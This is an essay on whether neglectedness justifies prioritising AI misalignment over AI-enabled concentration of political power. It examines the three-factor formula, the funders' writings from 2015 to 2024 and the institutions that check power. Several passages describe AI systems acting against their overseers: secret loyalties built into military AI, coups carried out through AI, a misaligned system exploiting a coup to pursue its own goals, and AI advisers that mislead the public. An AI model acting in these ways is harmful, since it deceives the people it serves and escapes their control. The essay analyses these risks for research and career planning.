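# Neglectedness as a reason to put AI misalignment before the concentration of political power

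## The two risks and the three-factor test

People worry about at least two dangers from advanced artificial intelligence (AI): that AI systems will pursue goals nobody meant them to have, and that a few people will use AI systems to rule everyone else. People choosing a career or a grant in the field often hear an argument for working on unintended goals first. Its proponents say that political scientists, lawyers and civil society groups have studied and resisted the abuse of power for generations, while almost nobody works on preventing AI systems from pursuing unintended goals. They reason that the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than those who join later, so a newcomer does more good on a problem that few others are working on.

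The argument developed in two overlapping communities, the effective altruism movement and the rationalist community. Effective altruists try to find where effort does the most good, using evidence and argument, and the movement's donors funded much early AI safety work. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest early funder among them. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the same movement, publishes rankings and profiles of world problems for people deciding what to work on. The rationalist community is the network around the online forum LessWrong. Its members care about reasoning well and took up AI risk early.

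### Misalignment and power concentration

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a small example from July 2025. Engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had instructed the chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to match the tone of the user it was answering. A few days later Grok was posting praise of Adolf Hitler, which nobody at xAI had wanted. 80,000 Hours traces such episodes to the way developers train these systems. They adjust trillions of numbers until the outputs look right, and cannot write the desired behaviour in directly. People fear a much larger failure, in which systems more capable than any human run much of the economy and nobody can correct their goals any longer.

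Power concentration means a small group gaining largely unchecked control over political decisions, whatever method it uses. For example, in September 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected government, and a junta under Augusto Pinochet closed Congress and ruled by decree. The plotters needed soldiers across the country to obey them.

Power concentration is AI-enabled when it happens because a small group controls advanced AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn in 2029 to do AI research as well as human scientists. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under one council. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. By 2035 the executives of Apex and one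 other firm could seize the council but don't need to, because systems they control draft most of the proposals and filter what everyone else reads. Power could concentrate faster through an AI-enabled coup, in which someone illegitimately seizes a state using AI systems to do work that once needed many human supporters. An official might have military AI trained to obey him personally, a developer might build in a secret loyalty, or an attacker might hack the systems. 80,000 Hours' definition of extreme power concentration requires more than a coup in one country, since a few people must end up making all the important decisions about the future.

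The two risks overlap. If an army's AI system is secretly loyal to its developer, it is misaligned from the army's point of view even though it obeys the developer perfectly. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, a post on LessWrong, one participant argued that a person who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI with the seizure of power and cannot easily have humans check on it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to pursue its own goals. This argument concerns a hypothetical case and has no track record to support it. If it is right, some of the work against coups is also work against misalignment, which makes it harder to count how many people work on each risk.

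### The formula

Funders and advisers in effective altruism compare problems by three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness, the opposite of crowdedness, is how few people or how little money already go to it. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. Holden Karnofsky worked out an informal version of the test around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher in Oxford, made it quantitative in late 2014. 80,000 Hours first scored solvability by qualitative judgement. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* records its switch to estimating the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve, perhaps 10% or more where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow.

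In the quantified form, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains, the three factors multiply:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person) = good done / extra person

The first bracket is scale, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way between tractability and neglectedness. This leaves marginal impact, the good that one more person does. Someone choosing a career wants to know this amount, which can differ enormously from the good that everyone in the field does together.

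Low crowding raises the last bracket. One recruit to a field of 10 people increases its workforce by 10%, and one recruit to a field of 1,000 increases it by 0.1%. Whether the recruit also does more good depends on the middle bracket, since a 10% increase has to produce about as much progress in the small field as in the large one. The usual reason to expect this is diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives an example from global health. Expanding childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 dollars. Large funders have since paid for most of that work, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life.

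### Logarithmic returns

To get from "diminishing" to a number, one needs a curve. The standard choice is logarithmic. If R is the quantity of resources already at work on a problem and V is a constant, the total value achieved is

V · ln(R)

and the value of the next unit is the slope of that curve,

V / R.

When a problem has ten times the resources, the marginal impact of adding more is one tenth as large. Equivalently, each doubling of resources adds the same amount, V · ln(2), whatever the starting level. 80,000 Hours reasons that if one problem receives $1 billion a year and another $10 billion, doubling either brings the same proportional progress, but costs $1 billion for the first and $10 billion for the second.

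*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the three-factor product holds whatever the returns look like, because its terms cancel by definition. It becomes informative only if we also assume that scale and tractability stay constant as resources grow. Marginal impact is then a constant divided by R, and summing it over all the resources spent so far gives the logarithmic curve, with V equal to scale times tractability. So anyone who argues that a problem is better to work on because it is equally large and tractable but less crowded has assumed logarithmic returns, knowingly or not.

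Suppose two problems have equal scale and tractability, but one has 10 workers and the other has 1,000. Suppose also that solving 1% of either does 500 units of good, and that 1% more effort solves a further 0.1%. Then V is 5,000. An extra worker adds about 5,000/10 = 500 units on the small problem, which is 100 times the 5,000/1,000 = 5 units added on the large one. (The exact ratio is nearer 95, because adding an eleventh worker is a large enough increase for diminishing returns to have a small effect.) The 80,000 Hours scoring table gives the same hundredfold difference. A problem with ten full-time staff gets 10 points and one with 1,000 gets 6, and every two points stand for a factor of ten. 80,000 Hours starts to be reasonably confident that one problem beats another when the gap reaches four points, although it warns that the true differences are probably smaller than the scores imply.

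The evidence for logarithmic returns is decent but rough. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for areas made up of many disparate problems, using "law" as loosely as in Moore's law. Under this law, a field whose resources grow exponentially produces results at a steady rate. Drug development fits this pattern, since the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown about linearly while spending rose exponentially. Cotton-Barratt expects the rule to fail at the very start and the very end of a field, and cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found returns closer to a square root in young fields. That matters for AI, where the fields were young. If both problems in the example followed a square-root curve, the advantage of the small one would shrink from 100 times to 10.

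Some problems pay off only when somebody finishes them, and people often describe AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals intended for them, in this way. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* derives a similar rule for this case. Let the effort needed for a solution lie somewhere between x and y, with every doubling in that range equally likely to be the one that succeeds. If others will spend E in total, within that range, one more unit raises the chance of success by

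1 / (E · ln(y/x)).

If the problem could need anywhere from 100 to 1,000,000 years of work, and everyone else contributes 1,000 years, one extra year adds about 1 chance in 9,200 of solving it. Joining is still less valuable when more people work on the problem. It is also less valuable when the range is wider, because any given year is then less likely to be decisive. E is all the effort that others will have spent by the deadline, so a headcount taken today is a poor substitute for it.

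Many people applied the three factors by asking whether a problem was big, whether it was overlooked and whether anything could be done, and then forming a judgement without doing the arithmetic. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, observed that the product of the three factors equals expected value under idealised definitions, but that people probably don't typically apply them this way.

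### Where a problem begins and ends

The problem has to be defined before anyone can count the people working on it. 80,000 Hours warns that a well-chosen narrow problem tends to beat a broad one. For example, combating malaria looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of it. The same guidance asks users to assess scale and neglectedness for the same problem. The argument for misalignment is vulnerable here because misalignment is a narrow problem and political power is a very broad one. If a comparison uses the stakes of AI-enabled power concentration but the headcount for the whole study of power, it measures scale and neglectedness for two different problems.

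A defender can answer that the wider work still helps. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, by people who aim at the problem, and treats indirect effort as lowering tractability. For instance, few researchers study the causes of ageing as such, but general biomedical research has probably produced most of the progress against it, so doubling the small specialist field would achieve less than its size suggests. Likewise, a constitutional lawyer's work on emergency powers is indirect effort against an AI-enabled coup. How much that work lowers the value of the next specialist depends on the relevant share, the fraction of general work on political power that also helps against AI-enabled concentration of power.

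### Three meanings of "neglected"

In the formula, "neglected" means that few resources go to a problem, which can be checked by counting them. In ordinary speech, it more often means that a problem gets fewer resources than it deserves. That judgment already depends on the problem's scale and tractability, so using it in the formula counts those factors twice. The size of a field doesn't settle whether it is neglected in this ordinary sense, since a million workers may be too few and ten may be all the field can use. According to 80,000 Hours' profile, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Someone who concludes from this that the world neglects the abuse of power is using the ordinary sense, and doesn't contradict someone who calls the subject crowded in the formula's sense.

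People also call a problem neglected when others care about it less than they do. 80,000 Hours reasons that someone who values a cause ten times as highly as most people do can expect ten times the impact from working on it, judged by their own values. Its main example is future generations, who cannot vote or buy anything. This kind of neglect is a better guide than a count of the people working on a problem, because it offers a reason why so few people work on it other than that informed people looked and saw no way to make progress. But it separates the two risks less well than one might expect. People alive today have plenty of selfish reasons to resist a tyrant, which helps explain why many people already work against the concentration of power, but an AI system beyond anyone's control would harm them too.

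The dispute depends on several questions that the formula doesn't settle. The first is whether misalignment should be compared with the concentration of power in general or only with the AI-enabled part, and how large that part is. The second is whether those who set political power aside as crowded treated biosecurity and cybersecurity the same way, since governments and companies also employed many people in those fields. The third is how new the AI-specific routes to power are, and in particular whether theories of coups that assume soldiers might refuse an order apply to AI systems that would not. For both risks, someone also has to show that more effort would help, since a field can be empty because the problem is too hard.

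## What funders and career advisers wrote, 2015 to 2024

People usually present the neglectedness argument as a history in which the funders and advisers who set the first priorities in AI risk looked at political power, found that others were already working on it, and chose misalignment instead. Several of them published their reasons at the time, so readers can check this history against those writings.

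The reasons that funders and career advisers published are narrower. Open Philanthropy put both accidents and the misuse of AI by authoritarians in its top tier of risks. Holden Karnofsky described unemployment and inequality as less neglected risks. A writer for 80,000 Hours said something similar about present-day AI policy, but called policy for more advanced AI relatively more neglected than technical safety research.

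### The 2015 investigation

Open Philanthropy first wrote at length about AI in a "shallow investigation", its name for a brief look at a field that helps it decide what to study further. It came out in August 2015 as GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), because Open Philanthropy was then a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It is now on the funder's own site as Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

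The summary gives two examples of what could go wrong. People might weaponise AI or use it as "a tool for social control", or someone might create an extremely powerful agent whose values conflict with humanity's interests. A later passage expands on the first example. Governments could use machine learning to analyse their surveillance data. Systems better than any human at planning, hacking and social influence could be powerful tools for whichever government or organisation held them.

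In the same passage, Open Philanthropy describes a scenario in which an advanced AI system might improve or even automate the management and strategy of a country's military operations. If another country expected this, the expectation alone could destabilize relations between the two, including nuclear deterrence. Open Philanthropy reports that Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at Baidu and one of its scientific advisers, and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that this "may be one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI", and potentially among the most challenging to address.

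The scenario describes a danger between two states, both of which could be democracies. Nobody in it seizes power at home, so the remark is not an early warning about dictators. It does show that an influential adviser thought people's deliberate use of AI was understudied in 2015. He also thought this risk might be unusually hard to reduce, which counts against working on it under the three-factor test.

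Open Philanthropy went on to write that all the scenarios in the passage, including social control, seemed "potentially as important" as the loss of control over an AI system, though people had analysed and debated them less. The organisations most active on AI risk were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit doing mathematical research, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. Each had about $1 million a year, and neither had made such scenarios "a major focus". According to a footnote, Open Philanthropy's paragraph draws on a conversation with Amodei, who reviewed and approved it, so it isn't independent support for his remark.

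In this first document, neglectedness counts in favour of working on the human use of AI. Open Philanthropy didn't count political scientists in its investigation, and someone who believes the usual account could fairly object to that. If thousands of them already studied authoritarian rule, two small institutes devoted to AI and other existential risks might well leave it alone. But Open Philanthropy did consider older fields as a source of methods. Its questions for further study included how far it could adapt approaches and funding models from international peace and security or nuclear weapons policy. It did not suggest leaving the subject to those fields. It also listed the question of how large the risk from misuse was compared with the risk from loss of control, so it hadn't yet ranked the two.

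The investigation was much more specific about technical work. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, the other scientific adviser, suggested research on getting algorithms to learn values, making systems recognise when their predictions are unreliable, and keeping them robust when their surroundings change. All of this bears on unintended behaviour. Open Philanthropy also thought it was too early to advocate regulation, and guessed that technical research was particularly unlikely to lead to regulation.

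### Karnofsky's three reasons

In May 2016, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI a major priority that year. His post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, has the same main title as the investigation. He was especially interested in "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and sorted its dangers into three groups.

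The first group was misuse risk, harm from people using AI for bad ends. Karnofsky wrote that transformative AI could be a tool of "authoritarians, terrorists, or other power-seeking individuals or institutions", and he thought the potential damage was nearly limitless and possibly permanent. Still, he didn't want misuse scenarios to dominate thinking about AI. The second group was accident risk, harm from AI behaving in unintended ways, which covers what people now call misalignment. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was unlikely overall, but likely enough to matter given the stakes.

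The third group held risks from the widespread use of AI without any particular accident or misuse. His example was automation, which could worsen inequality and leave many people with poorer jobs. Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely" to focus on this group, for three reasons:

- The harm would probably develop gradually, leaving time to respond.
- It would be less extreme, and in particular less likely to amount to a global catastrophe.
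- It was "somewhat less neglected than the other risks".

Karnofsky did use the crowdedness of a subject as a reason to give it less attention. But misuse by authoritarians is one of "the other risks" in his third reason, which puts it on the neglected side of the comparison. That reason is also weak in context, because he lists it last, qualifies it with "somewhat", and would have reached the same ranking from the first two reasons alone.

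In the third group, Karnofsky was writing about jobs and well-being, and he put people seeking power under misuse. His first reason, that gradual harms leave time to respond, might apply to slow concentrations of power if the third group were stretched to include them, since economic inequality can turn into political control, as in the Apex AI scenario.

He also thought the field needed leading machine learning researchers to work on the technical challenges, and more institutions with policy expertise to consider what governments and companies should do as transformative AI approached. Within the policy work, he was "particularly interested in frameworks for minimizing future misuse risks" and thought questions about surveillance and drones could be a starting point.

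Karnofsky gives several reasons why a funder with these views might still spend more on accidents, and none of them is that other people were already dealing with misuse. He worried that paying people to think and talk about misuse would give them an incentive to attract as much attention as possible, which could lead governments to regulate AI too early and do harm. In the three-factor test, this is an extreme worry about tractability, because extra effort would make the problem worse. He did not conclude that Open Philanthropy should stay out, because he thought premature regulation was already a risk and careful public analysis might reduce it.

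He was also more confident about the technical work. He could list open problems that researchers might start on right away, such as designing a system that will not tamper with its reward signal. He said only that he "preliminarily" felt there was useful research to do on misuse and policy.

His remaining reason is about the order of work. Experts disagreed widely about how serious accident risks were. If technical research found promising ways to reduce them, people could turn to misuse, and if it showed that the risks were large and difficult, the research would be extremely valuable. A funder who accepts this reasoning can start with accidents while believing that misuse is just as important and neglected. The argument is weaker if time is short, because transformative AI could arrive before the technical questions are settled, and the turn to misuse would then come too late.

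### What 80,000 Hours told its readers

In April 2016, 80,000 Hours announced its profile of AI risk in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. The article named "catastrophic accidents or misuse" as the dangers and put total funding at well under $10 million a year. The main opportunity it offered was research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics to keep an AI's actions and goals in line with human intentions. Such research addresses accidents much better than misuse, since a dictator also wants an AI that follows his intentions.

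In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (2017), Robert Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, put the risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. He counted fewer than 100 people working directly on the problem, and guessed that doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk. From these estimates, he scored AI 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability.

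He compared the roughly $9 million that work on AI safety would receive in 2017 with two other budgets to show how little the world was spending. More than 100 times as much went into speeding up AI, and 26,000 times as much into biomedical research. Neither comparison involves political science, law or civil society. He claimed that AI safety was neglected compared with AI development and medicine, which isn't enough to decide whether to work on misalignment or on political power.

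Wiblin recommended policy research as well as technical research. His list of key issues included unemployment, arms races between countries or organisations, the use of AI in war, and how to choose the goals of a system that would transform society. He did not list a government or company using AI to entrench itself, though the question about goals comes close, since whoever chose those goals would hold great power. He warned that bad policy could lead to disaster even if researchers solved the technical problem. He also thought work in this area could easily do more harm than good, for example by telling governments about the strategic advantages of AI and so encouraging a race.

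The closest source to the usual account is *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at FHI, wrote for 80,000 Hours in June 2017. Brundage (2017) divided AI policy into short-term and long-term issues. The short-term issues were those that societies already faced: liability for driverless cars, small-scale job losses, algorithmic bias and "increasingly automated surveillance". He thought research on them "less likely to be highly impactful since it has received more attention to date". He therefore treated surveillance, one of the main ways a government can use AI to control people, as less neglected than the long-term issues.

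Brundage called AI policy and strategy "just as important" as technical safety research, and said that policy and strategy had become relatively more neglected because the number of technical researchers had grown so fast. His examples included how to avoid an arms race, how to distribute the benefits of advanced AI widely, and how open AI research should be. He also counted as strategy the question of whether AI itself should be narrowly or widely distributed, which is close to asking who should hold power. He estimated that less than 10% of all AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems. He separated work on present AI from work on future AI, and both include questions about political power.

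A later career review, *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, repeated the judgement that policy and strategy work was as important as technical research and currently more neglected. It put the number of full-time technical researchers at perhaps 20 to 50, with "only a handful" of people working on strategy or long-term policy. If a handful means five, the technical field has 35 people, and progress is equally easy in both, then one more strategist does about seven times as much good as one more technical researcher (35/5 = 7). The review mentions a job opening in December 2021, though its headcounts may be older.

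In August 2022, 80,000 Hours replaced its AI profile with Benjamin Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, which estimated that around 300 people worked directly on the problem. About two-thirds did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, policy research and advocacy. Hilton's 90% confidence interval ran from about 100 people to about 1,500, wide enough to change the neglectedness score by more than two points on the 80,000 Hours scale. He estimated that spending in 2020 was around $50 million. His overall guess for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years was about 10%.

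Hilton's description of the danger was broad enough to include both misalignment and the concentration of political power. Harm could come by accident or deliberately, "for example, if AI systems worsen geopolitical conflict", and an existential catastrophe could be a permanent disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction. His count of 300 people working on the problem was narrower. When a reader asked how the number could still be so low, he replied that he was counting work on existential safety and leaving out broader AI ethics and safety. He had reasons to think much of that wider work wasn't very relevant to existential risk. In biosecurity, by contrast, he thought much of the policy work on major pandemics also helped against the worst ones.

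The relevant share could be high for AI-enabled power concentration, as Hilton thought it was for pandemic policy, or low, as he thought it was for AI ethics. He made no such comparison for political power.

### Dafoe's agenda and two books

The 2015 remark about FHI was soon out of date. By 2016 Bostrom, who directed the institute, had drafted a paper on the politics of superintelligence, later published as *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020). His co-author Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, then moved to Oxford to lead research on AI governance.

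Dafoe drafted a research agenda for the new field in July 2017, and FHI released the first full version in August 2018. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) wrote that AI's risks plausibly pose extreme governance challenges, including inequality, a world market controlled by a few companies, shifts in national power and "reinforced totalitarianism". In slides on the extreme challenges of near-term AI, Dafoe specified that a state might use it for mass surveillance, intimate profiling of individuals, persuasion tailored to each of them, and repression by lethal autonomous weapons.

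80,000 Hours passed these ideas on to its audience. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) introduced an interview with Dafoe by explaining that extreme risks could emerge even from the AI of 2018 if people simply added more data, sensors and computing power. Another 80,000 Hours interview covered whether AI could help stabilise authoritarian regimes. So 80,000 Hours discussed political control with its readers, although the scored profile of 2017 had little on it.

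Dafoe's career fits poorly with the usual account that political science already had the subject covered. Dafoe, a political scientist, told an effective altruist conference in 2017 that "urgent research is needed on AI grand strategy", and he started a field to do it. But researchers have an interest in finding their own topics understudied. His remark also covered relations between states and the arrival of superhuman AI, so it can't be read as a judgment of how well political scientists understood authoritarian rule.

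His list also helps explain how the subject could be overlooked. Dafoe described surveillance and repression as extreme challenges that AI could pose soon. Brundage had put automated surveillance among the short-term issues, which he judged better covered. Readers who followed his advice might well have left the subject to short-term policy researchers. Those researchers mostly worked on other things, if Wiblin was right that think tanks concentrated on driverless cars, employment and autonomous weapons.

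Two books presented entrenched human rule to a wider public as a serious long-term danger. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discussed the possibility of a permanent dystopia, including one that a small group imposes on everyone else. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI in the next century at about one in ten, higher than for any other single risk. He ranked the risks by probability, so misalignment would come first even if equal numbers of people were working on each. William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to value lock-in. He argued that advanced AI could allow whoever held power, human or machine, to keep their values in force indefinitely.

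### Where the money went

Spending gives a rough check on these statements. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on AI Impacts by a researcher who had gathered budgets across the field, put total spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, with about $10.5 million forecast for 2017. Nearly all of the 2014 spending went to MIRI, which did technical research, and FHI, which worked mainly on broad strategy and did a little technical work.

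AI strategy's share of spending then fell. Total spending doubled in 2016, but strategy budgets grew by only about 20%. At those rates, a 50% share would have fallen to 30% in a single year. Strategy covered much besides political power, so work on power alone received an even smaller share.

Part of the shift comes from how the figures were calculated. AI Impacts assumed that each safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, far more than one at a small non-profit. Several researchers moved from non-profits to Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which raised technical spending without adding anyone to the field. The field was small in any case. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows and DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers.

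Even so, funding did not closely match the stated priorities. Karnofsky had put misuse in the top tier and asked for more policy institutions, and Brundage thought policy was as important as technical work, but non-technical work fell behind. An AI Impacts post suggested at the time that this was because the steps to becoming a technical safety researcher were easier to specify and improve than the steps into strategy or policy. A funder could pay for a doctorate in machine learning and know roughly what to expect, but no equivalent course existed for AI strategy, and the post proposed that someone set one up.

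That explanation is about the supply of people, and it would apply even if no political scientist had studied power. The post mentioned crowding once, when it said that many people from outside the AI safety community were moving into near-term AI policy, although they had produced relatively little so far. Brundage thought this same part of policy had received more attention.

The spending figures don't show whether Open Philanthropy followed what Karnofsky wrote, because they cover the whole field and 2016 was too early for his announcement to have had much effect. Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk had already funded, through the Future of Life Institute, a strategic research centre connected with FHI. That centre and FHI itself were the only large centres for AI strategy. In *Potential risks from advanced AI*, a 2017 talk on Open Philanthropy's plans, Dewey said he wanted strong people in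 policy as well as machine learning.

### Stated and reconstructed reasons

A stated reason is one that somebody gave while making a choice, and a reconstructed reason is one that somebody gives afterwards to explain it. Reconstructed reasons can be correct, but people tend to remember the past as more orderly than it was, and they often remember the reason they now find most convincing.

Karnofsky's stated reasons included his fear of premature regulation and his preference for problems that researchers could start on. Brundage's was that he thought short-term policy had received more attention. The explanation about training also dates from the time, but it was an observer's guess at why spending had gone the way it did, and no funder gave it as a motive.

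The usual account differs in two ways from the reasons funders and advisers gave. It treats political power in general as crowded, when they had named only unemployment, inequality and present-day AI policy. It also treats only misalignment as neglected, although Karnofsky had included misuse and Brundage had included long-term policy. The second difference matters more for someone choosing a career, because a reader who applied the neglectedness rule to what 80,000 Hours published in 2017 would have had a reason to choose AI policy over technical research.

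Both changes may have come from how people remember what they read. "Inequality" and "surveillance" both belong to the general subject of power, so someone might easily remember remarks about them as remarks about the whole subject. The technical recommendations were also much more concrete than the policy ones, which could later lead people to conclude that the advisers had never thought policy neglected. This is a guess, and testing it would take interviews with the people involved.

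Some in the community defended the focus on misalignment without mentioning crowdedness. An undated answer to newcomers on LessWrong, *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, accepts that AI could help authoritarian regimes through persuasion and surveillance, but argues that preventing misuse would not be enough because well-meaning people could still cause a catastrophe by accident. That is true, but Wiblin had pointed out in 2017 that solving misalignment would not be enough either, so neither point helps a newcomer choose which of the two to work on.

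80,000 Hours has since changed its ranking. It published a profile of extreme power concentration in 2025, and it now lists the use of AI by dictators and others to concentrate power among the world's most pressing problems, alongside loss of control. These later statements don't explain why it gave the subject less space in 2016.

Published documents are also an incomplete record, because much of this community's reasoning took place in conversation and in forum threads. Someone who remembers hearing in 2016 that political scientists were already studying power enough may be remembering correctly. That would show that people in the community believed it, but not that Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours set their priorities for that reason. The reasons they gave in public were different.

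## The case that other institutions already worked on political power

Whether or not any funder acted on it, the claim that other people were already dealing with political power could be a good reason to work on misalignment. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Large and lasting institutions exist to check political power, including courts, legislatures, competition authorities, universities and civil liberties groups.
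2. These institutions have expertise, money and legal standing.
3. One more person adds little to them.
4. Misalignment had no comparable institutions when effective altruists and rationalists first chose their priorities.
5. So the next person did more good by working on misalignment.

The conclusion also requires the two problems to be about equally large and equally tractable. The argument's claim about misalignment is almost literally true for 2015, when the organisations most active on AI risk were two small institutes, MIRI and FHI. The institutions for checking power are also clearly durable. American courts have struck down unconstitutional laws since 1803, and the American Civil Liberties Union dates from 1920. It is harder to say how much of this established work there is and what a newcomer could add to it.

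### Counting the established work

Political scientists are the easiest group to count. The American Political Science Association (APSA) was founded in 1903. In its annual report for 2024, APSA (2026) gives its membership as more than 10,000 on one page and over 13,900 on another. These figures include students, retired academics and schoolteachers, and many members study voting or relations between states rather than how rulers seize and keep power. But the figures exclude political scientists who never joined, as well as the lawyers, historians and sociologists who study the same questions.

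Nearly 6,600 people attended the American Political Science Association's (APSA) 2024 annual meeting, and Goodman (2026) reports slightly more registrations for 2026 in *Treasurer's Report to the Membership*. The 2024 meeting had over 1,400 panels, and its theme was democracy. "AI and Democracy" was one of five discussions that APSA highlighted, so political scientists had noticed AI, although that title could cover topics as different as fake election videos and military coups.

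APSA's operating revenue in 2025 was $10.45 million, according to Goodman's unaudited figures. That is almost exactly what AI Impacts forecast for the whole AI safety field in 2017. The APSA figure leaves out most of the cost of political science, because universities pay most researchers' salaries.

Governments spend much more on democracy assistance, which supports elections, courts, independent media and civil society groups in other countries. The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts American allocations at about $14 billion over fiscal years 2018 to 2023, or more than $2 billion a year (*Democracy Assistance*, 2026). Carothers, Kleinfeld and Youngs, in *What Future for International Democracy Support?* (2025), give $2.56 billion for 2024 and rank the European Union second, with a main programme of €1.47 billion over seven years. American democracy assistance alone was therefore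 about 200 times as large as the spending forecast for AI safety in 2017.

But all of this American money was for work overseas. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and a programme for election officials in Tunisia would do little to stop an American company or president from misusing military AI. The totals also leave out democracies' spending on their own courts, legislatures and election authorities, which is more relevant to that danger.

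Counts of members and dollars leave out legal powers. Competition authorities can demand a company's documents and go to court to stop a merger, and civil liberties lawyers can represent someone whom the government has wronged. AI safety researchers in 2015 had no such powers. A count of these institutions' staff would overstate the effort against AI-enabled power concentration, because most competition officials deal with ordinary mergers and cartels, and most anti-corruption investigators deal with bribery and theft. But it also wouldn't show how much a few of them could matter, since one successful case could keep two leading AI companies from merging.

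### What one more person adds

One recruit adds about 0.01% to the membership of the American Political Science Association (APSA), but would have added more than 1% to the AI risk field that Wiblin counted in 2017. The difference may be larger in practice, because applicants compete for jobs at established institutions. Whoever takes one of the roughly 1,000 jobs that employers advertised through APSA in 2024 usually displaces another qualified applicant who would have done similar work. Someone who started working on alignment independently in 2015 did not displace anyone.

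The record of democracy assistance partly supports the same conclusion. Carothers and colleagues observe that autocracies have hardened and democracies have weakened for two decades, despite tens of billions of dollars and euros in aid. They think the work was inadequate, though not necessarily pointless. If that much money achieved little, one more ordinary recruit would probably achieve little too. But the same record also counts against the view that existing institutions are already dealing with the abuse of power well.

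A more serious objection is that a newcomer to an institution need not do the same work as everyone else there. A political scientist who asked in 2016 what happens when a dictator no longer needs soldiers would have had few competitors, and could have drawn on a large discipline's methods, journals and contacts in government. The crowding figures are therefore a poor guide for someone who would have specialised in AI, though they do apply to someone who would have joined to do standard work.

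### Resistance from people who would lose

Counts of staff and money leave out people who have reason to resist a seizure of power even without help from philanthropists. Legislators would lose their seats, judges their authority, firms their markets and voters their say, and rival states would face a stronger opponent.

In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and banned the National Assembly's activities. Legislators got past police and soldiers into the assembly building and voted within hours to lift martial law. They later impeached Yoon, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office. *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* (Youngs and Carothers, 2026) calls South Korea one of the most notable recent examples of an established democracy resisting a threat. Foreign governments sometimes help too. Carothers and colleagues describe how the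 United States used its military partnership with Brazil to press the Brazilian armed forces not to back an attempted coup by Jair Bolsonaro in 2022.

80,000 Hours accepts much of this argument. It expects people who are powerful today to fight hard to keep their power, and thinks preventing AI-enabled power concentration is in almost everyone's interest.

Alignment research had no such defenders in 2015. A misaligned AI system in control of the economy would harm legislators and companies too, but no legislator's seat or company's market share depended on preventing it. AI developers had a commercial reason to fix failures that customers would notice, but that reason is weaker for failures that appear only once systems are very capable.

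The main reply is that self-interested people can resist only if they see what is happening in time. Yoon announced martial law on television, so everyone knew what to resist. 80,000 Hours describes several ways AI could make a concentration of power harder to see. Companies and governments have reasons to hide what their systems can do, and some of this secrecy may be legitimate, because disclosure could leak sensitive information. Progress could be so fast that only people with the best AI systems could follow it. People may also come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, whether by design or through carelessness.

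The Apex AI scenario illustrates how biased AI advice could keep people from acting in their own interest. The US president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. Other companies and most of the public have good reason to support him. But economic models from the council's AI systems predict collapse if he blocks the merger. Members of the public consult their own AI advisers, which are mostly weaker versions of the two companies' products, and are told that the merger serves the national interest. The proposal fails. The story spans six years, so the people who lose have time to act but don't. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how likely this is.

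Some evidence suggests that institutions can be unprepared even for changes they can see. GAO visited El Salvador, Georgia, Sri Lanka and Tunisia to study American democracy assistance. After reports of antidemocratic acts by some of these governments, American officials moved aid from government bodies to independent groups. The officials told GAO that programmes lost momentum and that people were confused about how to proceed. GAO reviewed 12 awards and found that the agencies had not planned for this in any of them, even though the awards were meant to support democracy.

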